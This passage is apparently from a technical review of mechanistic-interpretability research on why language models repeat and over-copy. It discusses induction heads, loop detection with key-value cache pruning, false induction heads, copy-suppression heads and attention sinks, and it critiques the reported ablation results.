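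Damping the heads only after detecting a loop might reduce accuracy far less. The model's answer in those tests was a single label, so a detector that checked only the generated text would never have triggered damping, and accuracy would not have dropped. In longer outputs, the loss would depend on how often the detector fired by mistake. If full damping lowers accuracy by 30 points and the detector wrongly fires in 1% of normal texts before the model reaches its answer, the average loss would be 0.3 points.

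But false alarms would be most common in text that repeats for good reason, such as tables, song lyrics and computer code, where the model most needs to copy. An average over all texts could hide a serious loss in these cases.

Switching induction heads off partway through generation also leaves some of their earlier output in place. A model normally stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. These vectors still contain what the induction heads contributed before they were switched off, and the remaining heads can read it. This should help the model keep track of its prompt, but it might also help a loop continue.

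No published study seems to have damped induction heads only during a loop. The closest is *LoopGuard*, which also acts only during a loop but changes the key-value cache, not the heads. It checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, for text that compresses unusually well, and for a run of steps in which the model gives one token a probability above 0.9. If at least two signs are present and the repetition persists, LoopGuard deletes the repeated text from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text, and some recent text from outside the loop.

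The researchers tested LoopGuard with greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops. In one set, which asked for facts from news articles in a fixed format, Qwen3-1.7B looped every time without LoopGuard and 1.3% of the time with it. On a separate set of questions about long documents, answers scored 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache, so LoopGuard did not appear to harm normal use.

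They also compared different triggers.

| When the cache is pruned | Texts that loop | Interventions per text | Share of interventions that came early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0 | – |
| All the time | 79.8% | 12.5 | 57.6% |
| After a run of confident predictions | 35.4% | 7.6 | 21.2% |
| When several signs of a loop persist | 1.3% | 4.8 | 1.7% |

Pruning the cache constantly was more disruptive and less effective than pruning it in response to a loop. Timing could matter as much when damping heads, but the cache results can't establish that. Deleting the repeated text prevents every head from copying it, including heads that a prefix-matching test would miss, whereas damping a few dozen heads leaves the text available to the others.

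Even with the repeated text deleted, LoopGuard had to intervene almost five times per text, so the models often went back to looping. The risk of relapse would be greater if the heads were only damped, because the old copies would still be in the cache when the heads came back on and could again draw most of their attention. An experiment would therefore need to measure how many texts leave the loop while the heads are damped and how many return to it afterwards, and compare damping alone with damping combined with deletion of the repeated text.

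## One looping text produced by two kinds of prompt

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui removed heads to study loops that arose without a request, while Wang and colleagues asked their models to repeat a word. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon tested whether these two kinds of loop depend on the same parts of the model by having a model write the same loop after two different prompts.

The original version of their paper contains the measurements of probability, attention heads and sampling. A revised version adds analyses of how the loops develop during training and which tokens the model attends to while it repeats itself.

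### The matched design

Their main model was Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. They took 16,000 sentence openings from the Pile, the large text collection the model was trained on, and had the model continue each one with greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop 82.5% of the time, which gave about 13,200 natural loops. The repeated phrases varied in length and averaged 25 tokens, about one sentence.

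They then made a second prompt from each loop by removing the original opening and showing the model the repeated phrase twice. One opening, for example, offered a free download of the film *Justice League: Doom*. The model continued with an offer of *Mortal Kombat: Legacy* in the same format, then repeated that line. When given the *Mortal Kombat* line twice instead of the opening, the model again repeated it. Prompts of this second kind led to a loop every time.

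Both loops consist of the same tokens, so the repeated words cannot explain a difference between them. This is an advantage over comparing requested rows of "apple" with spontaneous loops about other subjects. But the text before the loop still differs. A natural loop follows an opening that the model can still draw on, and at first there is no earlier copy of the phrase. A prompted loop begins with copies already in place and little else to attend to.

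### Confidence over the cycles

In natural loops, the model's confidence was high from the early cycles on. It gave the chosen token a high probability, and entropy was low. In prompted loops, confidence was low at first and rose sharply around the second cycle. The two conditions became more alike as the loops continued, and in both the model ended up giving each token a probability close to 1.

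An induction head cannot explain high confidence in the first cycle of a natural loop, because there is no earlier copy of the phrase to find. Part of the difference between the two versions follows from the experiment's design. Greedy decoding selected each token of the natural phrase because it was the most probable one after that opening, and the same words are less probable without it. The self-reinforcement effect would then make both versions more probable with each copy, starting from different probabilities.

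High average confidence can also hide a low probability on the most important token, the one that restarts the phrase. Suppose that this token has a probability of 0.40 and the phrase's other 24 tokens each have 0.95. The average is still 0.93, although the model came close to leaving the loop. Looking at the restarting token separately would help explain why a loop continues.

In natural loops, entropy was already low before the heads that favour copying peaked, which is further evidence against reading low entropy as a sign of "induction head toxicity".

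### Scoring each head for or against the cycle

Mahaut and Franzon measured what individual heads contributed by converting each head's output into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. This shows which tokens the head's output would favour if it went directly to the model's final step. They then compared the score for continuing the cycle with the score for breaking it. In simplified form, the comparison is

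s_h = (W·o_h)_continue − (W·o_h)_break

where o_h is the output of head h and W converts a residual-stream vector into logits. If a head adds 0.9 to the logit of the token that continues the loop and 0.2 to that of a token that would end it, its score is 0.7. A negative score means that the head favours leaving the loop.

Unlike attention weights, this score separates heads that copy from heads that suppress copying. But it measures only a head's direct effect. A previous-token head writes information that an induction head uses later, so it could be essential to a loop and still score near zero. The same problem affects any head in an early layer, since many later layers can use or transform its output before the model picks a token.

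### Shared heads and separate heads

Two heads in Pythia-1.4B, L4H4 (layer 4, head 4) and L9H9, favoured the cycle in both natural and prompted loops. In natural loops they peaked about two cycles late. L8H12 was active only in natural loops, and L10H2 only in prompted ones.

Many heads across the network each contributed a little to natural loops, and they did so early. Prompted loops depended on a few strongly active heads, while several others worked against the repetition and grew more active as it continued. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that these opposing heads may suppress competing continuations, but call their exact role uncertain. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small shows that a model can have heads that work against repetition, but nobody has shown that the heads in Pythia work the same way.

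The effect of an ablation would depend heavily on how widely the contributions are spread across heads. In a hypothetical natural loop, 40 heads might each add 0.1 logits to the lead of the repeated token. In a prompted loop, five heads might each add 1.2 logits while ten others each subtract 0.2. The heads add a total of 4 logits to the lead in both cases, but removing the five strongest leaves 3.5 in the natural loop and −2 in the prompted one. Damping a few heads could therefore end one loop and hardly affect another that looks identical.

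Opposing heads complicate the choice of which heads to damp. In the same example, halving the output of all 15 heads in the prompted loop would reduce their total from 4 to 2, because it weakens the opposing heads as well as the supporting ones. Halving only the five supporting heads would reduce the total to 1.

### Whether induction heads join a loop that already exists

L4H4 and L9H9 peak late in the natural loop, which is consistent with the loop forming in two stages. Other components would start the repetition, and heads that match earlier text would contribute once there was a copy or two to match. In the prompted condition, the copies are there from the start, so the same heads can contribute immediately.

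Mahaut and Franzon propose that in natural loops the model first uses broad information from its context, then shifts toward a local strategy as the repeated text fills more of that context. They do not call L4H4 or L9H9 induction heads. They selected the heads by their effect on the logits, which could also have picked out a head that looks for the current token itself or one that favours frequent words. The usual prefix-matching test would help settle whether these two are induction heads.

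Even if they are induction heads, their timing could also mean that they add support no longer needed to sustain the loop. The model is already confident before they peak, and many other heads promote the same token.

The head results are correlational, because Mahaut and Franzon recorded the heads' outputs without removing or damping any of them. Ablating L4H4 and L9H9 could distinguish the explanations. If these heads only join later, removing them before the phrase first recurs should prevent few loops. If they have become necessary after two or three cycles, removing them at that point should end many loops, but if they are redundant it should end few. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that, in another model, removing the strongest induction heads at loop onset ended more natural loops than removing random heads, which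 suggests that induction heads do contribute to looping.

### Smaller and larger models

Mahaut and Franzon repeated the measurements on Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B, with 1,000 texts instead of 16,000. The small model relied mainly on the same two heads in both conditions, and their activity jumped at the second cycle. It also tended to repeat very short phrases. The separation between natural and prompted loops may therefore develop only in models that are large enough.

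The 6.9-billion-parameter model behaved more like Pythia-1.4B. Many heads appeared to contribute to natural loops and few to prompted ones, and several heads again opposed the prompted cycle. Its probabilities rose more steeply and its entropy fell faster than in the small model. Mahaut and Franzon treat its head results with caution because they had to run the model at reduced numerical precision to save memory.

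They also concluded that larger models loop less, citing earlier work by Ivgi and colleagues, but their own figures support this only in part. Natural openings led to loops in 98.9% of cases in Pythia-70M, 82.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 83.1% in Pythia-6.9B. The smallest model clearly looped more often than the other two. Pythia-6.9B has nearly five times as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B, but the difference between their rates is well within what chance would produce with 1,000 texts.

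### How the two kinds of loop develop in training

The revised version also compares how the two kinds of repetition develop during training. The heads behind prompted repetition gradually specialised into a dedicated network. Natural repetition appeared early in training, and Mahaut and Franzon found no defined circuit for it.

If natural loops appear before the copying heads have specialised, those heads cannot be necessary for looping at that stage. This is some of the stronger evidence against induction heads as the original source of natural loops, but it is less informative about a fully trained model. A model early in training may loop because it has learned little beyond which words are common, and the same model may later loop at a similar rate with the help of copying heads that have since formed.

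Induction heads also form early in training, in the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues described, so saying that natural loops appear "early" does not establish which came first. The most useful comparison would track the rate of natural loops and the prefix-matching scores of the same model over training. A jump in looping when the scores rise would suggest that induction heads add to a tendency that was already there.

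The revision also reports that in natural loops, the model attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information, a category that would include line breaks and punctuation. Mahaut and Franzon interpret repetition here as a fallback for when the model cannot retrieve relevant material from its context. This is plausible because a head's attention weights must add up to one, so some tokens receive attention even when none are relevant.

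Attention to a line break is still compatible with induction. In the film example, a line break follows "Download" each time. When the model reaches "Download" again, an induction head should attend to the earlier line break and raise the probability of another one. The head would appear to be attending to an empty token, but it would be copying as expected. Telling retrieval from a fallback requires checking whether the attended line break follows a match for the current text or could be any line break in the passage.

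Tracking heads over training and inspecting their attention both strengthen the case that the two kinds of loop differ. But neither analysis removes a head, so they leave open which heads a natural loop needs.

### What sampling changes

Mahaut and Franzon also tried to disturb the loops with top-p (nucleus) sampling, varying both the threshold p and the number of copies already in the text. They measured how many outputs still contained repetition and how closely the new cycle resembled the one from greedy decoding. They scored the resemblance with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

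When the text contained few copies and p was below 0.5, almost all outputs still looped, but often with different words from the greedy cycle. Their resemblance to that cycle fell below 0.5 in both conditions and below 0.25 in natural loops.

With more copies, prompted loops reproduced the greedy cycle closely even at high values of p, while natural loops kept varying. The paper is less clear about whether sampling also made natural loops rarer. One passage reports little effect on the amount of repetition, but the next reports a lower proportion of it, so the change in wording is better supported.

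The film example shows how large the difference could be.

| Setting | After the *Justice League* opening | After the *Mortal Kombat* prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Repeats the *Mortal Kombat* line | Repeats the *Mortal Kombat* line |
| p = 0.2 | Repeats the *Justice League* line (resemblance 0.26) | Unchanged (resemblance 1) |
| p = 0.6 | Writes about a superhero film with a female lead (0.0) | Unchanged (1) |
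| p = 1.0 | Lists video formats for another title, without repetition (0.08) | Unchanged (1) |

At p = 0.2, sampling is the same as greedy decoding wherever the leading token has a probability of at least 0.2. For the natural text to change, there must have been a point where no token reached that level. This was likely at the start of a new line, where many film titles could follow. After that one choice, the model again gave nearly all the probability to a single token at each step, and the text settled into another loop. The second loop is unsurprising, because the model looped after 82.5% of all openings and Mahaut and Franzon were using openings that had already led to a loop.

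In the new loop at p = 0.2, the model took most of the line from its own prompt. This looks like copying, although this condition supposedly has no dedicated copying circuit. This single example suggests that the opening gives the model other material to repeat, whereas the prompted text has only one line. That difference may explain some of the extra variation in natural loops, with the same copying heads active in both cases.

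Small differences in the model's confidence could have a similar effect, because they compound over a phrase. Plain sampling reproduces a whole 25-token phrase 78% of the time if each token has a probability of 0.99, but only 28% of the time at 0.95. Two loops sustained by the same mechanism could therefore respond very differently to sampling if the model gave slightly lower probabilities to the tokens in one of them.

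Mahaut and Franzon conclude that similar repetition can come from partly independent mechanisms that interact as the model writes. The head measurements support this conclusion better than the sampling test does. A stronger sampling test would place each natural opening in front of the prompted copies, so that both conditions contained the same alternatives. It would also compare only outputs with the same number of copies and similar token probabilities. If natural loops still varied more, neither the available text nor the model's confidence could explain the difference.

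## Over-copying from the prompt

A model can over-copy without falling into a loop. For example, it may copy one wrong answer from its prompt and then stop. Self-reinforcement can't build up in such a short output, so the copied token must already be more probable than the correct one when the model starts its answer.

### Recalling a list in order

Language models tend to copy even when the prompt gives no reason to. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 Small and Medium architectures from scratch, then gave each model 500 common tokens in random order, followed by a repeat of one of them. If the list contains "R D B T H M" and the prompt ends with another "B", an induction head should raise the probability of "T".

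After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token that had followed the cue had risen roughly tenfold. When the researchers switched off the heads with the highest induction scores, about 5% of the total, the preference for that token disappeared. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that induction heads produce the preference in these small models, because the order was random and the meaning of the tokens therefore cannot explain it. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the copying does harm, since a random list has no correct continuation.

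In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven newer models. Four are transformers, and the other three (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma) are state-space or recurrent models, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text. In each prompt, a cue token appeared several times among random tokens, followed by a different token each time, and the prompt ended with the cue again.

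All seven models gave the successors a higher probability than the other random tokens, but with so many successors, each had only a small probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was roughly 0.003 when the cue had occurred three times and 0.0008 when it had occurred 20 times. The table shows, in units of 0.00001, how far the average probability of a successor fell in the transformers when the researchers switched heads off. A negative number means a rise.

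| Model | Top 10 induction heads off | 10 random heads off | Top 100 induction heads off | 100 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 3.8 | 22.4 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The researchers also tried ablating one head and 50 heads. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads, removing induction heads lowered the probability more than removing random heads did. The result is clear in Llama, where removing 100 heads, about a tenth of the total, cut the probability by roughly a quarter. In Gemma the differences were tiny, and removing ten induction heads slightly strengthened the preference.

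The state-space models copied in a similar way. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba have no attention heads, so a model can acquire this tendency without induction heads. Because those two models have no heads to remove, Bajaj and colleagues removed channels, which are single dimensions of the model's internal vectors. Removing the 5% of channels with the most influence on the successors cut their probability by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. In RecurrentGemma, the cut was 68%, compared with 43% for random channels. Removing only 1% gave inconsistent results. The drops are large partly because the researchers chose the channels by their influence on the same probabilities that they then measured.

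In a harder test, Bajaj and colleagues had the models choose between competing continuations. The prompt contained five short sequences with the same middle token, such as "B A H", "C A F" and "X A M", separated by long stretches of random tokens. It ended with "X A", so the right continuation was "M". Most models gave "M" the highest probability but also raised the probability of the tokens that had followed "A" in the other sequences. In the transformers, switching off induction heads often made this confusion worse. These heads therefore help a model choose what to copy, and weakening them could make it copy the wrong item instead of copying less.

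### Examples with wrong labels

Copying does more obvious harm when the prompt contains mistakes. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models text-classification tasks with up to 40 examples, all mislabeled. They swapped the labels consistently within each prompt, so in a toy task, every vegetable might be labeled "sport" before the model had to classify "beet".

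Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters. Its average accuracy over 14 datasets was 65.5% with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. As the number of wrong examples grew to 40 in tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J became about twice as likely to choose the wrong label they pointed to, so its errors were not random.

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the errors arise. This method converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into logits as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. In all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J's 28. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. They called this "overthinking", because stopping the model early would have given better answers.

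They then removed different parts of GPT-J after layer 16.

| Part of GPT-J removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong examples | Accuracy with correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward parts | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads recovered almost as much accuracy as removing the entire late layers, while removing the feed-forward parts hardly helped. This suggests that the heads cause the problem in that model. Removing the late heads in GPT-2 XL raised accuracy with wrong examples by only four points, and doing so in GPT-NeoX made no clear difference.

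Halawi and colleagues next looked for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and promote them. They gave each head a score:

PM = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of possible labels. Suppose there are three labels, and at "beet" a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the labels that follow other vegetables and 0.2 to the labels that follow animals and sports. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. The match here is between categories, since "beet" itself need not have occurred before. Such a head could do badly on the usual prefix-matching test, which uses exact repeats of random tokens.

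They chose the five heads with the highest scores on the toy task, about 1% of the model's heads, and set their output to zero. On average over the 14 real datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples and lowered accuracy with correct examples by 1.26 points. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with wrong examples and sometimes widened the gap. For GPT-J's average gap of 28 points, a 38.9% reduction would be about 11 points, of which a little over one would come from lower accuracy with correct examples. The 1.26-point loss is small compared with the large losses that Crosbie and Shutova measured after removing induction heads, perhaps because these classification tasks depend less on the examples than their letter tasks do.

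The five heads also promoted the wrong answers directly. On the toy task, their output raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was close to zero.

Whether following consistently wrong labels is an error is debatable, because if every vegetable in the prompt is a "sport", the user may be defining a new code. But the ablation also helped when the researchers assigned the example labels at random, which left no code to learn. It then closed 31.5% of the gap and lowered performance with correct examples by 1.58 points. With half the labels correct, it closed only 15.1%. The false induction heads therefore contribute to harmful copying, but most of the gap remained in every condition. Halawi and colleagues suggested that they may have missed some of the responsible components, or that setting heads to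 zero may have disturbed the model.

### Tests on newer models

The 2023 study included one newer model, Llama 2 7B, and found the same decline in accuracy in the later layers. When the examples were wrong, Llama 2's predictions after 19 layers were more accurate than its final ones on all 14 datasets. But the researchers removed individual heads only from GPT-J. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) explores stopping at an earlier layer as a safeguard.

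Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models on prompts with one wrong example among several correct ones. In one task, the examples showed calculations with an unknown operator, and the model had to work out whether it meant addition, multiplication or something else. In the other, it had to learn the meanings of invented words. Without examples, the models did no better than chance, so they had to rely on the examples in the prompt.

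One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points in the operator task. The models still lost accuracy when seven of the eight examples were correct. In the operator task, when the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the wrong example's rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B. The correct rule and the wrong one were both detectable in the early and middle layers, but the models became confident in an answer only in the late layers, much as in GPT-J.

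Jiao and colleagues traced the errors to two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend too much to examples in certain positions. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, reduce their support for the right rule when one example contradicts it. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. The late heads resemble false induction heads in position and effect, but here the model adopts a wrong rule instead of copying a wrong token. If it multiplies 3 by 4 because one example wrongly used multiplication, it writes "12", which may appear nowhere in the prompt. An induction head that copies tokens cannot produce that answer alone.

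False labels may work in a similar way. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how models learn from examples to add one to every sum, and compared the circuit with false induction heads. In both cases, the model first works out the ordinary answer and then applies the change that the examples suggest. The study also found two more groups of heads involved in processing false examples. This two-step account fits the late decline in accuracy, and "copying" may be too simple a description when the wrong labels are consistent.

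### Copying an answer from correct examples

Correct examples can also mislead a model. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, illustrate this with a task in which the model must count the vowels in a name:

New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →

"Florida" has three vowels, so the right answer is 3. An answer of "2" or "1" counts as a copying error, defined as any wrong answer that appears among the example answers. This definition also includes coincidences. If a model miscounts the vowels as two, that counts as a copying error even if the model didn't copy from the examples. In a task with only two labels, both of which appear in the examples, every wrong label counts as a copying error.

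Ali and colleagues looked for the cause in feed-forward neurons and did not change any attention heads. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They gave the model many vowel-counting prompts and kept those in which it made a copying error.
2. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the error with integrated gradients, a method that raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the effect.
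3. They averaged the scores over the prompts, tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in each block of the model, and kept the block and percentage that gave the best accuracy on other vowel-counting prompts.
4. They tested the pruned model on different tasks without choosing new neurons.

In simplified form, the score of a neuron with activation a is

score = (a / 20) · Σ ∂|P_copy − P_right| / ∂a

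where P_copy is the total probability of the example answers, P_right is the probability of the right answer, and the sum runs over 20 steps from zero to a. A neuron gets a high score if raising its activation widens the difference between the two.

The table shows accuracy before and after pruning, with four examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | BLOOM 560M | BLOOM 1.1B | OPT 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
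| Next letter of the alphabet | 0.46 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.19 → 0.31 |
| Present to past tense | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.19 → 0.30 |
| Smallest number in a list | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.44 → 0.41 |
| Country to capital | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| Place to continent | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.67 |

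Pruning helped most in tasks that change the form of a word or letter. It did little for naming capitals, since a model that doesn't know a capital will still get it wrong after it stops copying. A few results got slightly worse. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also improved on sentiment classification and counting objects.

The largest gains came with only one example in the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, pruning raised accuracy at capitalizing letters from 0.24 to 0.53. Removing the same number of random neurons raised it to 0.34, so part of the gain was not specific to the chosen neurons. With a second example, the unpruned model reached 0.96, so adding an example works much better than pruning where one is available.

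These results do not show whether induction heads cause copying errors. The neurons may respond to what such heads write into the residual stream, or they may favour the example answers independently. The method also worked on Mamba, which has no attention heads, so the problem can occur without them. A 130-million-parameter Mamba model improved from 0.09 to 0.73 on the capital-letter task with one example.

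The gains seem to conflict with the GPT-J ablations, in which removing the late feed-forward parts hardly reduced the effect of wrong labels. This is possibly because Ali and colleagues removed only a few neurons chosen for their link to copying, whereas Halawi and colleagues removed whole feed-forward parts, including neurons that may support the right answer. The tasks also differ in that a wrong label is one of the options the model chooses from, while the right vowel count in a copying error appears nowhere in the examples.

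*Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025) tested a case where copying cannot give the right answer because no example in the prompt has the correct label. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B still reached considerable accuracy with its induction heads almost fully suppressed.

### Heads that suppress copying

Models also contain components that work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one in detail, the head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head acts in three steps:

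1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next token, because it has just appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction at "and" and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

An induction head matches the current token to an earlier occurrence of it, whereas L10H7, a head in GPT-2, matches the token that the model is about to write. In one example from web text, L10H7 makes GPT-2 less likely to repeat "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess Adobe", where the right word is "passwords".

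McDougall and colleagues tested this description on the head's weights and on ordinary text. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. They also restricted the head to suppressing only tokens the model was already predicting, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. On average, the head improves GPT-2's predictions, so the model seems to copy too readily without it.

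Over-copying can therefore come from weak suppression as well as from strong induction. The following example uses hypothetical numbers and considers only two possible next tokens, "love" and "war". The lead is the logit of "love" minus the logit of "war".

| Case | Lead before suppression | Suppression | Lead after suppression | Probability of "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
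| Weak suppression | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Strong copying | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

With greedy decoding, the model wrongly writes "love" in both of the last two cases, in one because copying is too strong and in the other because suppression is too weak. Damping the induction heads would correct the strong copying directly. It might also hide the weak suppression, but the model would then be worse at copying where it should copy. Strengthening the suppressing head would be a more direct repair. Neither the wrong-label experiments nor the pruning experiments measured suppression, so weak suppression may have caused some of the errors in them.

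Real suppression varies in strength because L10H7 attends more strongly to a repeated token when the model predicts that token more confidently. This partly offsets strong copying, but it also weakens the effect of an ablation. Suppose damping an induction head takes 1.0 off the logit of "love". If the suppressing head then lowers "love" by 0.4 less than before, the net reduction is 0.6.

McDougall and colleagues found this kind of compensation, a form of self-repair, in sentences where John and Mary are at a shop, Mary hands something over, and the next word should be "John". When they removed the three heads that copy "John" into the output, L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer suppressed the name less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

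The detailed evidence for this mechanism comes from one small model, but opposing heads also seem to exist in newer models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) sorts the heads that contribute to few-shot answers in SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B into groups that include "copiers" and "brakes". These brakes may not work the same way as L10H7.

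## When repeating a word stops a model from copying it

When a user asks a model to repeat a word many times, the model often stops and writes about something else. The repetition ought to be easy to continue, since each copy makes the next more probable and an induction head has something to match at every step. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attribute this failure to attention sinks.

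An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks as tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. Sinks are normal, and Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token absorbs attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

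### What the researchers measured

Yona and colleagues measured the attention each token received and the length (norm) of the residual-stream vector at each position in LLaMA 1 7B, LLaMA 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In ordinary text, the first token has an extremely long vector in the early layers. When one word was repeated many times in a row, the copies had vectors about as long as the first token's and received about as much attention.

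The evidence that models fail to keep repeating a word is a handful of printed outputs, with no count of how often this happens. In one output, the text moves from the repeated word to the United States in the 19th century, then repeats sentences about social change and industrialisation until the sample ends, so a model that stops repeating one word can still get stuck in a phrase loop. The failure also matters for security, because models that stop repeating the word sometimes reproduce text they memorised in training.

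### How copies turn into attention sinks

The proposed circuit works as follows in LLaMA 2:

1. Heads in the first layer prefer to attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so their output there contains nothing but that token's own value vector. This marks it as first.
2. In the next layer, two feed-forward neurons respond to the mark and add very large numbers to the residual stream at that position.
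3. Heads in later layers attend strongly to the position with the large numbers, which makes it a sink.
4. In a long row of one word, the first-layer heads find almost nothing but copies of the current token. An average of identical value vectors is the same vector again, so their output is nearly what it would be for a first token.
5. The two neurons therefore respond to the copies too, and later heads attend to them as if each one opened the text.

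Step 4 depends on how much of the attention still goes to the words before the row. Yona and colleagues proved that in a one-layer model, the difference between the last copy's vector after attention and that of the same token standing alone is at most

2·r·k·e^δ / n

where n is the number of copies, k is the number of other tokens before them, r is the length of the longest value vector, and δ limits how strongly a head can prefer one token over another. The difference shrinks toward zero as the row grows, and they extended this limit to models with many layers.

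The row of copies may need to be long because the tokens before it also draw attention. For example, if five other tokens came before it and each drew 50 times as much attention as one copy, together they would hold 83% of the attention after 50 copies, 20% after 1,000 and 6% after 4,000. In the real models, sinks appeared after about 450 copies (LLaMA 1), 1,000 (LLaMA 2), 1,200 (Mistral) and 4,000 (Llama 3).

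A short row is enough if nothing comes before it. Gu and colleagues gave models 64 copies of one token and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Mistral 7B, LLaMA 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the share of such heads fell from over 92% on natural text to zero. The first token was still a sink, but so was every other copy, and the attention spread out among them. Gu and colleagues proved that this happens in models with relative position encodings because identical tokens at the start of a text have identical hidden states. If attention is spread evenly over 64 copies, the first receives only about 0.07 on average. In GPT-2 XL, which adds a different learned vector at each position, the copies have different hidden states, and the share fell only from 77% to 62%.

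### Interventions on the circuit

Yona and colleagues found the neurons in step 2 by listing those that added most to the first token's vector, then setting these candidates to zero and checking whether the copies' vectors became shorter. In all four models, disabling one or two neurons shortened the vectors of both the first token and the copies, which is good causal evidence that the same neurons act in both cases.

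The heads' preference for other tokens in step 1 appeared only in LLaMA 2, so the first-layer account may not fit the other models in detail. But a later experiment supports the main idea, that a token becomes a sink when its attention output contains only its own value vector. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads that treated this token as a sink rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, 51% in Qwen2 7B and 47% in Pythia-1B. In Mistral 7B it rose only from 4% to 15%.

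Neither experiment shows that sinks make a model stop repeating, because both measured the model's internals and not its output. The circuit also does not explain every case. Some words, including "dust", produced no sinks in LLaMA 2 even after long repetition. In one printed example, Pythia-12B stopped repeating a word after only 50 copies, far fewer than any of the four models needed to form sinks. Yona and colleagues did not report which neurons, if any, were responsible for this.

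### The patch and its side effects

The proposed fix keeps the copies from becoming sinks without changing the first token. While the model reads its prompt, the fix takes a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and writes that value at every later position. It does the same for each token the model generates.

Sparing the first token is probably important. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) tested a different way of weakening sinks and found that removing them completely made models worse, while moderate weakening improved results.

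Yona and colleagues checked the patch on five standard benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | LLaMA 1 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

They call these changes negligible, which is fair for the two LLaMA models, except on TruthfulQA for LLaMA 1. But Mistral lost between half a point and a point on every benchmark. None of the five benchmarks directly measures copying from the prompt, so the scores cannot be compared with the losses from removing induction heads.

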